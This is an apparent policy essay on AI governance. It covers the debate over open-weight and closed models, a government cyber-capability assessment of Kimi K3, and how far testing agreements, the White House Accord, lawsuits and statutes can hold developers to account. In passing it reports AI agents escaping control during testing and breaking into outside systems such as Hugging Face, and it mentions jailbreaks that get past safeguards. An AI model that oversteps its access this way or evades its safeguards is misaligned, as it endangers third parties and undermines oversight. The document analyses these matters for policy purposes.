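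More than 270 companies had signed within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Many of them would profit from the policy they recommended. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, which broadly favoured open weights, pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of organisations run their own models, and that Meta's free models take business from rivals without hurting its advertising. OpenAI also signed, only days after its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had described a world dominated by open-weight models as "a dystopian hellscape".

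The law lecturer David Atkinson disputes the idea that openness spreads power. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), he argues that open models have not displaced the dominant companies, and that there is little evidence that they benefit society more than closed ones do. He used to be a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, one of the most open developers. He accepts that openness helps research and proposes an exemption for genuinely non-commercial work, but he thinks open developers should otherwise follow the same rules on copyright, privacy and safety as everyone else.

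His objection is stronger against the claim that openness has already broken up the market than against the narrower claim that it reduces dependence on suppliers. Open weights may do little to reduce Nvidia's or Google's market power, but they give a hospital or a foreign government an alternative when a supplier withdraws.

### The case for control

The main argument for control is that nobody can recall published weights. If criminals discover that an open-weight model will write convincing ransom notes, the developer can publish a safer version, but the criminals will keep the old one. Even the companies that signed the July statement accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace.

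Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards, and some models have few to remove. In 2023 the senators complained that LLaMA wrote a note from a fake son asking a parent for money, while ChatGPT refused to. Three years later, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 and found that it helped to develop attacks without resistance.

After the LLaMA leak, Jack Clark, who had defended the staged release of GPT-2 at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, wrote that nobody fully knows what these models can do. He argued that the more of them there are in circulation, the greater the chance that somebody discovers "a genuinely dangerous feature" in one that is already widely available. An assessment before release reduces this risk only for dangers the assessors think to look for. The developer of a hosted model can still act on what it learns later.

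Control does not prevent misuse, though. The senators themselves noted that people had used ChatGPT, which is closed, for malware, phishing and fraud, and UK AISI has kept finding ways past the safeguards of newer models. Users also have to trust the company in control not to abuse its position.

The best-known advocates on both sides avoid extreme demands. Dario Amodei replied to the July statement by saying that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, according to AI Central. He wanted stricter export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two measures would protect Anthropic's business as well as the public, and so would the tests to some extent, since large companies can more easily afford them. But it is hard to see why open models, which nobody can recall,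 should need less testing before release than closed models, which their developers can switch off.

### What one more release adds

A marginal-risk test is more useful than general arguments about openness for deciding whether to publish a particular model. The test estimates how much harm the release would make possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. An assessor picks a specific harm, works out what an attacker could achieve without the new model, measures how much further the model would get them, and allows for existing defences. OpenAI used a simple form of the test in 2019 when it compared the full GPT-2 with the smaller version it had already published, and Anthropic did the same after the suspension of Fable 5.

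Cyberattacks are the best domain for weighing openness against control, because two government institutes have compared an open-weight model with an older open model and with closed ones. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights.

The institutes ran two tests. The first, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The second simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which the institutes estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

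| | GLM-5.2 (already open) | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 is a moderate improvement on GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. It got six steps further into the simulated network on average, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. However, the simulated network had no defenders to notice the intrusion and respond, so the model would probably do worse against a company with a competent security team.

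Kimi K3 adds no ability that closed models lack, because several publicly available closed models have completed the network attack and the strongest succeeds six or seven times out of ten. But the institutes tested those models without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. Kimi K3 should therefore be compared with what an attacker can get from the protected versions, which depends on the attacker's skill. A team that can get past the safeguards gains little from a weaker model, except that nobody monitors the team or closes its account. A less skilled criminal who can't get past them gains much more from a model that never refuses.

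The added risk from Kimi K3 seems real but modest, and falls mainly on small organisations with weak security. Semafor's columnist similarly thought that current Chinese open models couldn't do much damage yet, that a ban would be impossible to enforce, and that people should prepare for stronger models. This finding about cyberattacks doesn't carry over to other domains. A model that adds very little to the risk of cyberattacks could still help a great deal in designing a pathogen, where there may be no comparable open model to measure it against.

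The test also has the weakness already visible with GPT-2, since each release raises the baseline for the next. Kimi K3 scored 7.8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. If each new open-weight model improved by the same amount, the seventh would outscore the leading closed models, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own release had added little.

An assessor can guard against this by also measuring each model against a fixed threshold, such as completing the simulated network attack in more than half of all attempts. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was well below that threshold, and the strongest closed models were already above it. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, one will cross it by about February 2027.

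## What makes the agreements binding

A threshold for dangerous abilities protects the public only if someone can hold a developer to it. A developer that releases a model against an assessor's advice may have broken a contract, a public promise, a statute, or no obligation. Who can object depends on which of these applies.

### What a court can do with a private contract

Courts usually respond to a broken contract by awarding damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other had kept the contract. This protects developers much better than assessors. If an assessor reveals an unreleased model's abilities to a rival, the developer can claim its lost sales, although it has to prove them. If a developer cuts METR's access short, METR loses very little money because it charges no fee, and most of the loss falls on the people who would have read the report.

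A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, when money would not repair the harm. A developer has a fairly good case for one if an assessor is about to publish trade secrets, since nobody can make them secret again. An assessor that wanted to stop a launch would need a promise to enforce, and neither set of terms OpenAI has published includes a promise to hold a model back until the assessor is satisfied.

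Members of the public normally can't sue to enforce these agreements. In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, along with anyone they meant to give that right. A safety test benefits everyone a dangerous model might harm, but a developer is unlikely to intend to give millions of strangers the right to sue it, and commercial contracts often explicitly rule this out.

The threat of losing access probably matters more in practice than the threat of a lawsuit, and only the developer can threaten to cut off access. An assessor can refuse to put its name to a result, but the launch goes ahead anyway.

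A contract could go further by requiring the developer to wait 14 days after any report of a serious fault, and by making a state attorney general a party so that someone with public duties could enforce the delay. No developer is known to have offered an assessor such a term.

### Government testers without a veto

Government institutes also test AI models under agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had partnerships with the US institute now called CAISI since 2024. Both companies had renegotiated these partnerships by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI said the new terms reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The terms of testing can therefore change when the administration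 changes, without a vote in Congress.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified settings. They are meant to help the government understand what the models can do and to encourage "voluntary product improvements". CAISI has not announced any power to block a release. If it objects, the developer may fix the problem, postpone the launch or release the model anyway.

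CAISI's position is also insecure. Tom's Hardware noted that it lacked permanent legal standing and that bills to grant it had not passed. Its previous director, Collin Burns, left after four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. A developer might reasonably wonder whether a tester this exposed to politics would treat all companies alike.

UK AISI likewise describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when Anthropic kept a new model from the institute. A request from the Trump administration seems to be part of the reason. The administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, and reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits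 Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain could do little about a foreign government's request to foreign companies.

In June 2026 the president ordered another voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The White House finalised the part on hacking abilities in August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House did not publish that part, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed it.

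The US government can stop a model by other means, as it did in June when it used export controls against Claude Fable 5. Those controls had nothing to do with the testing agreement. Officials with the power to act apparently made little use of what the model's testers knew, and the testers could not act on it themselves.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. The one-page text describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

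1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

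Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine reported that it created no new regulatory requirements. Suppose the external auditor discovers a week before a launch that the company's monitoring misses most attempts at hacking. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes the monitoring, but nothing obliges the committee to delay the launch or tell the government. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that the companies don't have to publish their audit results either.

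The Accord's central sentence is that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, criticized this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The negotiator wrote that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

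CFIUS can insist on firm wording because companies want its clearance for a deal. At the White House, the government's main leverage was the threat of regulation, and Trump had already resisted calls for new safety rules.

The criticism is slightly too harsh, because the text ends with a firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The companies have since accepted some dates too. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

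These dates make a failure easier to see, since from 1 January anybody can ask a company who its auditor is. But each company still chooses its auditor and decides how much the auditor may examine. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has already presented its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord. Those assessments cover only selected parts of its safety work.

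Six countries and ten companies signed a similar declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but accept no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta signed only the Accord. The Paris Call has the advantage of covering warnings between organisations, which the Accord's four layers omit. The Accord is firmer on outside assessment, because the Paris Call's "where appropriate" lets a company decide that a test isn't needed.

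### When a broken promise counts as deception

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences because the FTC enforces a law against deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains. A statement or omission is material if it is likely to affect what the consumer does.

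*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, applies this rule to an earlier set of White House pledges, from July 2023. Companies had publicly promised to test their models internally and externally, and some repeated the promises on their websites. The FTC can act when a company breaks a promise to consumers, even one it was free not to make. The agency had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes for protecting European customers' data. Vague wording is only a partial defence, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer.

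On this argument, a company that signed the Accord, advertised its independent auditor, and then quietly dismissed the auditor could face legal consequences. The case would be harder to make against a company that never advertised an auditor. Its lawyers would say that it had only expressed a belief about what companies should do, and that nobody chose a chatbot because of a document signed at the White House. The second point is weaker for business customers, since a hospital or bank may well choose a supplier for its safety controls.

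The FTC also has to choose to bring the case, since consumers can't sue under the FTC Act. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the AI Action Plan directed the agency to review its investigations and drop legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", though the agency still pursues companies for false claims about AI. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson opened an investigation into several leading developers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is also a vice chair of a White House task force that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

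Even a successful case would come too late to stop a release. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order about future conduct instead of a fine. It can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. Enforcing promises this way also gives companies a reason to promise less. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025, called for Congress to act instead. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she said in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

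### California's suit against OpenAI

Kelley Drye also noted that US states have almost the same powers against deception as the FTC. California used those powers on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a considerable number of people and that this danger outweighed the testing's social value. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so OpenAI could not have avoided it by saying less about safety.

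Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company that was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation.

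The other remedies matter more. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court order could in principle require better-isolated tests or outside checks, and a company that ignored it would be in contempt of court.

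OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The reply is partly fair, because other laboratories' models have also broken into outside systems, but it is a weak defence if OpenAI's own precautions were poor. No court has ruled on the suit's claims.

The suit may also make developers less candid. It relies on incidents OpenAI reported to the state and, according to the Associated Press, on OpenAI's published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that had looked less carefully for problems would have given the state less evidence. A court could counter this by treating openness as a reason to reduce the penalty.

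### OpenAI's commitments to two states

California already had an agreement with OpenAI. In 2025 the company wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, while keeping it under the control of the OpenAI non-profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected because they supervise charities' assets, but they agreed not to in exchange for commitments from OpenAI.

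The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is much closer to an enforceable contract than the Accord is. OpenAI agreed that its non-profit's Safety and Security Committee would keep the power to halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A San Francisco court resolves disputes, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

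The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a 2026 trial that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, reported this testimony and called it encouraging. Nobody has published which models were involved or why. An assessor's finding could stop an OpenAI release if it reached the committee and persuaded its members.

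The attorney general's power is more limited. He can go to court if OpenAI takes away the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't let him order the committee to halt a model, and it sets no fines. It also requires OpenAI to give advance notice of "any material changes" to the committee's authority, which OpenAI could read as permission to make such changes.

Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee can do its job, because its members serve part-time and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. In September 2026, all but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that OpenAI had promised to add, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who served only the non-profit. That promise is easier to check than a promise to put the mission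 first.

### What statutes add

The European Union has the strongest law of this kind. Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

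The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so it helps much less with open-weight models than with hosted ones.

Developers can sign the Act's code of practice to show that they meet their duties. Signatories agree to have qualified independent assessors test their riskiest models. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that searched properly but found no suitable assessor. The second exception could matter a great deal while assessors are scarce. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

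California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (Jenner & Block, 2025) describes it as the first US state law on frontier developers. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside assessors were involved. A developer that used no outside assessors would meet this last requirement by saying so. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

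SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties, which encourages cautious drafting. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain considers it a retreat from OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to working with outside assessors. Under the new framework, OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input". The change may also simply reflect lawyers' caution about wording that a court could enforce.

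New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the only part of the law that could have stopped a release.

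Illinois may go further. In May 2026 its legislature passed a bill, endorsed by OpenAI, that would require third-party audits of frontier developers, according to OpenAI Watch's *OpenAI Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The draft bill of June 2026 and the national policy framework published by the White House (2026) are only proposals. Anthropic circulated its own bill privately until Politico published it on 16 October. Under that draft, assessors would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates objected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

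The court test would protect companies from hasty decisions like the suspension of Fable 5, which Anthropic had good reason to resent. But a government would find the test very hard to meet. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which showed that the model's safeguards could fail, but not that a catastrophe was imminent. A judge would also have to understand the evidence in the few weeks, or days, between a model's evaluation and its launch.

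| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Against whom | Can a bad finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private assessment contract | The developer or the assessor | Each other | Not under any published terms |
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | Participating developers | Only if the developer agrees |
| White House Accord | Nobody directly; perhaps the FTC or a state, for deception | Six signatory companies | Only if the company decides to wait |
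| Paris Call | Nobody directly | Signatories | Only if the company decides to wait |
| OpenAI's memorandum with California | The state attorney general | OpenAI | Yes, if OpenAI's safety committee orders it |
| SB 53 | The state attorney general | Large frontier developers | No; fines afterwards |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | The state attorney general | Large frontier developers | No; fines afterwards |
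| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Developers that offer models in the EU | No approval needed beforehand, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### Voluntary terms or legal duties

The best argument for voluntary terms is the access developers have given under them. In 2025 OpenAI built custom configurations for UK AISI, showed it prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. SB 53 requires none of this. A legislator could hardly have listed these forms of access in advance, and a company that fears prosecution may show a government tester only what the law requires.

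Voluntary terms can also change quickly. CAISI and the developers added classified testing without waiting for Congress. SB 53, by contrast, still identifies frontier models by how much computing was used to train them, a measure that could become outdated. In the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the Accord on similar grounds because he thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

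But a company can abandon these terms as easily as it can improve them. UK AISI had some of the deepest access of any tester in 2025, but a year later it couldn't insist on seeing a new Anthropic model. OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to review the document at least once a year, yet Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months. A company is most likely to drop a promise when keeping it would delay a valuable product, which is also when the promise is most needed.

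A legal duty also applies to competitors. A developer that waits three weeks for an outside test loses less if its rivals have to wait too. This may be one reason some developers support legislation. OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that critical decisions about frontier safety should be made "by democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs". Such rules are also less of a burden for large companies than for small ones.

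The case for law is stronger on whether an outside test takes place, whether the assessor may publish an unfavourable result, and whether it may warn a regulator before launch. These terms depend less on the technology, so a statute could fix them with little loss of flexibility, and they are the ones a developer has the most to gain from keeping open. Assessors and developers can settle which tests to run and how deeply to inspect a model better than legislators can, because those choices depend on the technology. The EU comes closest to this division, with duties in the Act and methods in a code that is easier to revise, but it still leaves the assessor to negotiate the right to publish.
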